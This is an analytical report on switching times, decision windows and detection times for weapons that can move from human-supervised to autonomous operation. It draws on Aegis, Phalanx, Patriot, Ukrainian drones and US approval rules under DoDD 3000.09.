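# Latency thresholds for switching weapons from human supervision to autonomous operation

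## Human supervision, autonomous operation and the times between them

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a human, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Such weapons have existed for decades, and many of them operate this way only some of the time. A change of setting, software or standing order can switch the same gun or drone from waiting for a human's order to acting alone. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Any limit that relies on human supervision raises the practical questions of how quickly a military could remove the human and whether anyone outside would notice.

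The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the US have since adopted it, according to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The gun can search, judge threats, track, fire and check for a hit with no operator input during the engagement, but crews do not have to run it that way. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can "flip on the algorithm".

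Horowitz does not say how long the Phalanx takes to change modes, though his phrase suggests seconds rather than hours. The sailor at the console could see the change, but an officer on another navy's ship would see the same gun on the same mount before and after, and would probably learn of the change only once the gun fired, if then. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the US Army's Patriot air defence system also have modes with different amounts of autonomy.

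### Who selects the target

In this report, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what performs its critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but leaves both functions to a pilot is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its policy directive on autonomy in weapons, contains the most widely used definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, and people often describe the human as "in the loop". The weapon may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The operator can choose a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type, such as every tank of a certain model. Scharre, who led the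 working group that drafted the first version in 2012, regards this limit on groups as the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The Phalanx is one when its algorithm is on and a sailor is at the console. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, assesses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised in this way.

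In fully autonomous operation, no human can intervene in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a Russian drone that loiters over an area before it attacks. Ukrainian intelligence called the drone autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off all radio control.

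The Department has no separate category for that last case. Its term "autonomous weapon system" covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", supervised or not. A weapon that switches from supervised to fully autonomous operation therefore stays in the same American category, which makes the switch harder to regulate. Supervised weapons differ in that their operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requires enough time to act, but the definition sets no minimum, even though a sailor with half a second to press a stop button would be supervising in name only.

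A weapon's category also depends on how a military chooses to use it, not just on what it can do. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in swarms, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still has to approve or abort each attack. So a weapon that could plausibly count as autonomous is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one. If the approval step is the main difference between the two, removing it might take very little time.

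These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. That deadline has passed, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### A drone that finishes the attack alone

Suppose a pilot picks out a truck on a video screen and locks a small attack drone onto it. Jamming then cuts the radio link, so nobody can call the drone off as it flies the last kilometre by itself and hits the truck. One might expect the Red Cross, which wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, to count this drone as one, and the Pentagon to disagree.

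The Department and the ICRC agree on this case, in which a human selected the target and the drone then homed in on it. The Department lists homing in on a selected target among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, and the ICRC holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

The two definitions probably differ over munitions that lock on after launch. Horowitz describes a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is operating ahead and fires a missile towards it. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The Department still counts this as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the target the operator chose. The ICRC's test is whether sensor readings that match a generalised target profile, such as a radar signature, trigger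 the strike. By that test the missile looks autonomous, since any radar with the right signature would trigger the strike. This contrast is an inference from the two bodies' wording, and neither draws it itself. The ICRC could reply that the pilot did have one specific radar in mind.

| Weapon | US Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Drone homing on a target a human chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
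| Missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if procedures keep other targets out of the seeker's view | Not stated; probably autonomous on its test |
| Phalanx in automatic mode under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the American and Red Cross definitions as variations of one view. That is fair for the core idea, but the boundaries of each definition matter for a rule about switching, because somebody has to decide which change to a weapon counts as the switch.

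Some of the drones that Horowitz describes in Ukraine can continue to a target after jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, perhaps with a stored library of permitted targets. Two attacks by such a drone could look identical from the outside but differ in who chose the target. The drone is semi-autonomous if it continues to the truck its pilot chose, but if it searches its library and attacks a different vehicle, it has selected the target itself.

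A weapon can even become autonomous without anyone touching a control. In a hypothetical scenario from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Department's definition does not settle whether drones that then hunt for the tanks one by one are still attacking the group a human selected.

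Sari sees a deeper problem in these cases, which is that "selecting" a target has no authoritative definition. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find vehicles of a certain description, and it finds one. Read broadly, selection includes the operator's choice of category, so the human and the machine both take part in it. A narrow reading covers only the machine's discovery of an actual vehicle and leaves out the operator, who set the description. Sari would focus on how the operator and the system divide the tasks. The same difficulty affects the Geneva talks, whose chair proposed a definition in June 2026 that lists "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". Sari's point implies that some weapons may become autonomous through a gradual transfer of tasks rather than at a single moment.

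### Switching time, decision window and detection time

Arguments about speed and autonomous weapons can involve three quite different durations. The figures in the examples below are invented for illustration.

Switching time is the time from the decision to operate a weapon without human supervision until the weapon can operate that way. In a mode change, the crew switches to an automatic setting already installed in the weapon. If they need ten seconds to choose and confirm it, the switching time is ten seconds. Conversion means adding an autonomous capability to a weapon that lacks one, which could take months of writing and testing software.

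Switching time is measured from a decision, so it matters who makes it. A captain who already has authority to use the automatic setting only has to give an order. If a minister has to agree first, the switching time includes the time the minister takes to decide. Approval can also come years in advance. The Department requires senior officials to review many weapons with an autonomous mode before development and again before fielding, and a weapon that has passed both reviews may need only a commander's order within the limits of its approval.

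The decision window is the time a human has to assess one engagement and approve or stop it. If the gun must fire within eight seconds of the first warning to stop a missile, the operator's decision window is at most eight seconds. Each engagement has its own window, so a crew defending against twenty missiles has twenty windows, which may overlap, even though it may have switched the gun's mode only once.

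In fully autonomous operation, the human's last effective decision comes at activation, before anyone knows which target will trigger a strike. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, say this puts more time between the human decision to use force and its consequences. The ICRC concludes that an attack begins when the weapon no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets, so commanders must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike by then. For a weapon with several modes, that reasoning would seem to make the switch to autonomous mode the start of the attack. Sari disagrees about how much a commander can settle so early. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified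 at activation.

Detection time is how long an outside party needs to notice and confirm that someone has switched or converted a weapon. If inspectors collect a gun's control logs every 30 days and take five days to analyse them, a switch could go unconfirmed for up to 35 days.

With the first and last of these invented figures, detection takes about 300,000 times as long as the switch. A slow switch gives other states useful warning only if they can detect it before it is complete. The decision window does not affect how detection time compares with switching time. A weapon could give its operator a full minute to decide on each target and still be able to switch to autonomous operation in one second. Another could take four months to convert, even if its operator has only two seconds to decide. A rule that lengthens the decision window therefore improves human supervision but does not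 stop a military from ending it.

### Two meanings of latency

In engineering, latency is the delay between a command and its effect. A drone pilot on a satellite link experiences latency when the picture lags behind events. Switching time is the same kind of delay, but it applies to a decision about how to run the weapon rather than to a signal.

The other meaning of latency comes from nuclear policy. A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology to build a bomb but has not built one. Analysts measure this latency by estimating breakout time, the time the state would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. A Phalanx under close human control, with its automatic mode installed but unused, is latent in much the same way, and its switching time measures how close that mode is to being used.

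The term "high latency" causes some confusion because in engineering it means a long delay, while in the nuclear sense it usually means an advanced capability and so a short delay before the state could have a weapon. A proposal for a latency threshold makes sense only as a minimum delay.

The analogy with nuclear breakout is weak for mode changes. To break out, a state has to produce physical material in facilities that inspectors may be watching, whereas a mode change may involve no material at all. Conversion is closer to the nuclear case because it takes work, although much of that work may be on software and leave little to see.

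### No agreed minimum

No treaty or government policy appears to set a switching-time threshold, meaning a minimum switching time for a class of weapons. The Department uses a related term, "state transition matrix", for a description of how a system can move from one operating state to another. Changes to that matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. But the definition sets no duration for the transition, and the tests are meant to show that the weapon still works safely, not to slow it down.

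A proposal published in 2026 would give a human a five-second window to decide on an engagement. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep secure records of attacks so that investigators could later check whether a human had ordered them. These are the two closest proposals, but neither addresses latency thresholds for switching weapons to autonomous operation.

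## How weapons with several modes are switched, and how fast

Air and missile defences are the best-documented weapons that can switch between human control and autonomous operation, partly because investigators have examined their accidents in detail. No public source appears to give the switching time of Aegis, Phalanx or Patriot in seconds, but some of the steps are public. Most of these involve turning a key, choosing a setting or giving a spoken order.

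Often no single control switches such a weapon to autonomous operation. Before it can fire by itself, it must be in the right mode, its launcher must be free to fire, and a target must fit its criteria. A crew can meet the first two conditions hours apart, and whichever it meets last is in effect the switch, even if the crew thinks of it as something else.

### Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its operators write "doctrine statements", rules for what the system should do automatically when a target meets certain conditions. A hypothetical rule might cover any object flying towards the ship at low altitude and faster than sound. The crew can write such a rule long before a missile appears, so they may make many of their judgements about targets well before the mode change.

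Two further steps let the ship fire by itself. The crew selects a mode called Auto-Special, and someone turns the key of the fire inhibit switch (FIS), which disables the missile launchers when off. In the jargon of Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew "rolls FIS green".

Commanders decide how far along such a sequence a ship should be. *Weapon Posture 1*, a US Navy training slide that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, describes a posture in which a warship's firing devices are in place and the system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion". Crews adopt it for exercise firings or when operational commanders order it. The ship still cannot fire any weapon until operators move the system into "a more tactical mode". The slide cites a tactical note that seems to date from 1994, so current procedures may differ.

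The Navy's standard peacetime practice is to require an operator's permission before Aegis fires, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), which Montgomery wrote as a Navy commander at the Naval War College. The paper opens with a fictional scene in which a US destroyer sails near a Chinese-held reef with its FIS key off. Chinese missiles approach, and by the time the crew sounds the alarm, the ship has less than five seconds left. It launches interceptors too late. The scene illustrates why a naval officer might want the shortest possible switching time, though it isn't evidence of how long the real procedure takes. It also suggests that captains would tend to change modes during a crisis, when the other side would be most alarmed to learn of it.

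Phalanx has a simpler arrangement, with a manual and an automatic mode. Operators control it from a local panel or from a remote one in the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode, the gun's computer still identifies the target as a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires. Switching to automatic mode therefore removes one human action per target and leaves the machine's work nearly the same.

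On some ships, a mode change can cover more than one weapon. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training manual, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that combines data from several radars and other sensors. The system either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile and launches decoys by itself.

The US government argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW talks, that less human involvement might be more appropriate in defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. It reasoned that a machine can hit incoming projectiles with much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner.

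All of these modes are meant to be used with somebody watching. In *Army of None*, Scharre imagines a crew that sets an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, rolls FIS green, points the ship towards an area without communications and then gets off. He put the idea to Captain Galluch, a naval officer with decades of Aegis experience. It was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer immediately. The ship would go from supervised to fully autonomous operation when the crew left, because nobody would remain who could stop it. No setting would change at that moment, so a record of the ship's controls would not show the switch.

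### Patriot and the loss of the Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), the author of *Patriot Wars*, worked with it for more than 35 years as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a human authorises each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human halts the engagement. Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence it.

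Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once a human had given the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle almost alone. That was reasonable for the first minutes of a nuclear war, but Patriot had to work in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

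Patriot crews first used the automatic mode in combat during the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a human to take part directly in each engagement. The mode had been available but off limits for about seven years. For most of that time, the main barrier was the Army's own guidance, which it could change whenever it wanted. Operators only had to flip a switch to turn the mode on.

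During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The crew sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and launched a missile that killed the pilot and navigator.

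The inquiry found many contributory causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, and the descending Tornado met them. The criteria were based on missiles from all over the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery.

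The ministry calls this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters and a full picture of the airspace. It is less clear whether the Patriot was in automatic mode. The ministry reports that the crew had to decide whether to engage and launched the missile, which suggests that a human authorised the shot. But Hawley traces both 2003 accidents to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, and writes that the system could "remain" in that mode after the Tornado was lost.

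Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that proposed the five-second decision window in 2026, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. It credits this figure to *Patriot Wars*, but the figure does not appear in Hawley's account. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that the crew saw an object that would hit their radar "within seconds". The Ministry of Defence says the crew had "about one minute" to decide.

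The ministry's figure is the most credible of the three because the British board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses. But all three figures describe a decision window, and none measures how long the battery would have needed to change modes.

The difference matters for ARI's argument that when operators have ten seconds or less, the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. If the crew had a minute, the Tornado shootdown is weak evidence for that claim. It may instead show that a crew can approve the machine's recommendation even when it has time to question it, since the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.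 American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules.

### How an order to prepare fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

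Some time later, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false track's expected position, it turned on its own seeker and homed in on a US Navy F-18 that happened to be there, killing the pilot instantly. The Register (2004) identifies him as Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

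The table below, which follows from Hawley's description, shows what the order did.

| Patriot mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if a human authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless a human stops it |

The director expected the result in the top right cell, where ready launchers wait for permission. He got the one below it because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

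As its designers intended, the standby rule kept launchers from firing until a human acted, but it also changed which action started autonomous operation. Before the rule, a battery with ready launchers began operating autonomously when its crew selected automatic mode. Under the rule, a battery already in automatic mode began operating autonomously when its launchers became ready, and the person who caused that was at battalion headquarters rather than at the battery's console. A device that recorded only the mode setting would have missed the change.

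The same thing could presumably happen on a warship. If a crew leaves Auto-Special selected and relies on the FIS key to prevent a launch, turning the key is in practice the mode change. Switching time therefore depends on the weapon's state when timing begins. A battery in semi-automatic mode with its launchers on standby needs two steps to become autonomous, while one already in automatic mode needs a single order. Anyone measuring the delay would have to specify the starting state and check that the weapon was in it.

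After the second accident, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from an Air Force controller. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017. A military can therefore slow its own weapons without changing the machine, although the command that imposed this delay could presumably lift it with one order.

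### Drones with a switch

The Bumblebee is a small attack quadcopter that Ukraine received from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. C. J. Chivers described one of its attacks in the New York Times Magazine on 31 December 2025. The Connecticut Debate Association reprints part of his article in *This House opposes delegating lethal military decisions to artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing for student debaters.

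A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near the border, and Russian jamming had defeated two ordinary drones sent against the team. A Ukrainian pilot and his navigator then flew a Bumblebee drone over the village. They found the building on the drone's camera, compared it with a digital map and agreed that it was the target. The pilot locked the drone onto it and toggled a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but continued by itself, correcting its heading and speed, and exploded against an outer wall.

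The toggle switched guidance to the drone. The two men had already selected the target, down to one side of a particular building, so neither the Pentagon nor the Red Cross would count this attack as autonomous. But the crew gave up the chance to call the drone off after the link failed, even if a family walked into the warehouse.

A Patriot operator may select automatic mode with an equally small movement, but doing so lets the system choose what to shoot at. An observer could not tell from the two operators' hand movements alone which of them had delegated target selection.

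Chivers reports that a Ukrainian company called X-Drone has trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. If a toggle like the Bumblebee's started such software, the pilot would be handing over the choice of target as well as the guidance, though the procedure might barely change.

The Bullfrog, an American gun for shooting down drones, openly offers a choice between a mode with a human in the loop and one with full autonomy, according to Clayton Swope's December 2024 article for Breaking Defense, which the same debate briefing reprints. Swope wants militaries to use full autonomy only when battlefield conditions call for it. He sees the gun as a major advance over Phalanx because it combines sensor data with trained algorithms to identify hostile drones, instead of reacting to a single input such as a radar signature. A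 soldier may still be able to stop the gun in the "full autonomy" mode, in which case the mode would count as supervised in this report.

Swope presents the two modes as a way to limit autonomy, and they do let a commander keep a human in the loop whenever there is time. Because both modes are built in, the weapon can already operate autonomously when a soldier receives it and needs no conversion.

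### When the radio link fails

A supervised weapon can also lose contact with its supervisor. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone's designers or crew must have decided beforehand how it will respond. It might return to its launch point, hold its position until the link comes back, or continue the mission.

The first two options preserve the human's role, but a drone that returns wastes the flight, and one that holds drains its battery while the enemy shoots at it. Militaries that face heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to choose the third option. ARI, which wants Congress to require human decision time, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for removing the human. It adds that losing communications also creates the greatest danger, because no human can then correct a mistake.

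Continuing an attack after the link fails changes little for a drone like the Bumblebee, whose crew has already selected the target. Another drone might search an area for vehicles while an operator watches and can veto each attack. If that drone keeps searching and attacking after the link fails, it has switched from supervised to fully autonomous operation without anyone touching a control at that moment.

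The switching time is hard to define in this case because a person chooses the setting before take-off, but the drone changes mode only when it registers that the link is gone. In an invented example, a crew chooses "continue" at 8.00, a jammer cuts the link at 8.40, and the drone waits three seconds before it treats the link as lost. One could describe the switch as taking 40 minutes or three seconds. The shorter figure seems more useful for judging warning time, because a human could still stop an attack during the first 40 minutes.

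An enemy could also trigger this kind of switch by turning on a jammer, causing the drones to start selecting targets without supervision. Neither government would have ordered the change at that moment, and the enemy might not know how the drones were set. Swope expects autonomous weapons to encourage jamming in general, since a military that no longer needs the radio spectrum for its own drones loses little by blocking it for everyone.

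### Returning to human control

A switch to autonomous operation is less worrying if a human can quickly reverse it. The Pentagon's directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, and feedback on the system's status. CNAS (2023), the think tank that published Hawley's paper, reproduces the passage. *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise treats the ability to deactivate or override a weapon as a main purpose of its controls. Neither passage sets a time limit for returning the weapon to human supervision.

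The older systems give operators several ways to take back control. Phalanx has a manual mode. Patriot operators can halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. Aegis crews can prevent a launch with hardware cutouts that disable power, and these should work even if the software malfunctions.

Mechanical controls can fail too. Scharre compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a runaway machine gun, which keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger because the part that should stop it has worn out. To stop it, the gunner has to break the ammunition belt. In 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control on a South African firing range and killed nine soldiers. The cause was probably mechanical, and the gun was not an autonomous weapon.

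More often, the person at the controls has no reason to think anything is wrong. In the F-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18, since the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile.

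Going back to human control is harder than giving it up. A crew can select automatic mode without knowing much about what is in the sky. To take over again, they need to notice a problem, work out what is happening and choose the right action. Hawley reports that people who have only been monitoring a system are slower at all of this. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of Army air defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

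Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. If he is right, some weapons that their owners describe as supervised may already operate without effective human control, and a delay on the mode switch would not change that.

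## What it takes to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous

A drone that flies only under remote control has no automatic mode for its crew to select. To make it autonomous, a military has to add any sensors and computing power the drone lacks, write software that recognises targets, and train that software on suitable data. The military then has to test the system, take it through legal review and approval, train operators, and install it across the fleet.

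Nobody appears to have published how long a complete conversion took. Estimates range from the time it takes to install an update to more than five years. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about what the converted weapon should be able to do.

### Replacing the pilot

The pilot of an attack drone watches a video feed, notices a vehicle, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, and steers. Homing software can already do the steering, as it did for the Bumblebee. To make the drone autonomous, software must also take over the earlier steps.

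The new software has to run on the drone itself. Horowitz told Schneider that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, so they can't depend on a model in a data centre. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of American plans to use large numbers of cheap drones against a Chinese attack, lists batteries and onboard computing among the obstacles. Advanced AI models use a lot of energy, so developers have to trade speed and performance against efficiency. A drone that already has a good camera and a general-purpose computer may need no new parts, but a cheaper one may need both.

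How hard the software is to write depends on what the weapon has to do. Horowitz describes a weapon that attacks when an image classifier, checking one picture after another, finds a Russian tank. The Belfer Center study describes a much more ambitious weapon, which would interpret intent and apply the law of armed conflict with no link to a commander. The study recommends that military lawyers and targeting specialists help train it. Both weapons would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the second would take far more work.

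AI tools can now write some of the code. Under Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026, AI-generated code is treated as unverified, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Target selection is presumably a safety-critical function, so in the US these tools may save more time on writing the code than on checking it.

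### Training data for a new theatre

Software that recognises targets well in one country may fail in another. Project Maven, for example, is a Pentagon programme that has used machine learning since 2017 to pick out objects in surveillance footage. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition initially had suitable training data only from earlier American operations, mainly in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the US tried to use Maven to track the movement of refugees, it found that the software would not be useful there until new satellite images of Ukraine were added to the training data.

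ARI takes this account from a podcast interview with Katrina Manson and does not mention how long the fix took. Maven was also not selecting targets for a weapon in this case, and spotting refugees in satellite images differs from recognising a tank at close range. But the episode is good evidence that software which works in one theatre isn't ready for another as soon as a military installs it.

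The failure may also be hard to notice. ARI warns that a targeting model can give confident but wrong answers in an unfamiliar environment, and that neither the operator nor the system can reliably flag these errors as they happen. A commander could therefore believe a conversion was complete when the drones could fly and fire but not tell a tank from a tractor.

The delay from gathering training data should be shortest for a military that has already been fighting in the same place. Ukraine and Russia presumably have years of footage of each other's vehicles. The US has much less on China's forces, and according to the Belfer Center study, the intelligence from Chinese exercises is too limited to train autonomous weapons for a large war over Taiwan. The study suggests filling the gap with artificial training scenes, but treats reliance on them as a risk to manage. A military can also gather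 data years before it decides to convert any weapons, in which case this stage adds nothing to the switching time.

### New software or years of testing

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that conversion could be short or long. If a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets, they write, conversion "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They think that converting a remotely controlled vehicle with sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers might only require installing new software.

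Yet they also expect "militarily potent" autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing in autonomous operation, on a scale that would be difficult to conceal. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about having any autonomous capability and the second is about having one that a military would rely on in a major war. But they lead to very different switching times, so it matters which one applies to a given weapon.

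The Ukrainian drones that Horowitz describes, which can finish an attack after being jammed, offer some support for the first claim. Flying the last kilometre without a pilot is a narrow task. It takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, the pilot has already brought the drone to the right area, and the software may only have to recognise a few kinds of Russian equipment. A small classifier trained on good data could plausibly do this without years of testing.

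But Horowitz does not say how long the software took to develop, or whether Ukrainian units added it to drones they already had. He calls what is happening there "the early days". He also says Ukrainians have been working on drones with fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect, and the Belfer Center study reports that Ukrainian forces had gone back to wired controls. A cable several kilometres long is awkward for a drone to trail. If an update could quickly and reliably replace the pilot, fewer units would presumably use one, although cost and a wish to keep a human in control could also explain why they use cables.

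American programmes fit the second claim better. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks launched the Replicator Initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. According to the Belfer Center study, the Pentagon unveiled the first group of systems in May 2024 and a second group, with integrated software for autonomy, in November. The second group came nearly fifteen months after the launch, even though the department's second-highest official backed the programme. The study still put the fully autonomous weapons it described for Taiwan at least five years away. Its timeline ends in December 2024, so they would arrive in about 2030 at the earliest.

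That estimate is now almost two years old, and the US has since set faster goals. Army guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for "autonomous fires" and several other autonomous systems to reach units by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These are still only goals, and "autonomous fires" might turn out to mean launchers that drive themselves while soldiers still choose what to shoot at.

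On this evidence, a military that already had the hardware and data could probably carry out a narrow conversion much faster than Gubrud and Altmann's second claim suggests. Making a weapon that hunts for targets over a wide area without contact with its owner seems to take years. Neither conclusion is based on a measured conversion time.

The second claim is weaker even for advanced weapons, because Gubrud and Altmann accept that the testing could take place under human supervision. A military could therefore openly field a weapon as a supervised one, study how often its operators had to step in, and stop supervising it once they rarely did. By then it would have done much of the testing for fully autonomous operation without appearing to prepare for a switch. An army at war that uses up cheap drones every day can also try new software on real targets if it will tolerate the mistakes.

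### The American approval route

A weapon can be technically ready long before anyone is allowed to use it. The published US approval procedure, Directive 3000.09, explicitly covers converted weapons. An autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Scharre's annotated copy of the directive sets out both reviews.

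| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human control | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Controls, training and doctrine have shown that they allow it |
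| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Law | Preliminary legal review is complete | Full legal review is complete |

The directive does not forbid fully autonomous operation, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that a human has to approve each attack. But the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time or geography.

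The officials have to review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. A drone approved to attack tanks in a desert might need new approval before attacking them in a forest, which is sensible given what happened to Maven.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews but must still follow the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode. The second is a supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or massed attacks, as long as it attacks equipment rather than people. The third, added in the 2023 version, is a supervised weapon that protects uncrewed vehicles and also attacks only equipment. The fourth is an autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming,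 against equipment.

These exemptions make some later switches very quick, because a supervised gun that qualifies for one can already select and attack targets. If its crew stopped supervising it, the exemption would no longer apply, but the gun would need no conversion.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The directive's 2012 text required the approving officials to request the waiver together, but Scharre points out that the 2023 text replaced "and" with "or", so in theory any one of them can request it. Two officials, one to request the waiver and one to sign it, could therefore remove the senior reviews from the time it takes to switch a weapon to autonomous operation. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so that section would seem to remain in force.

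The directive sets no deadline for either review, and no public source appears to give the average time they take. Approval could take months in peacetime but only a few hours during a war.

### Faster approvals in 2026

The president ordered an update to the directive in June, but it does not appear to be public yet. His memorandum, NSPM-11, also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Any estimate of how long American approval takes may therefore need yearly revision.

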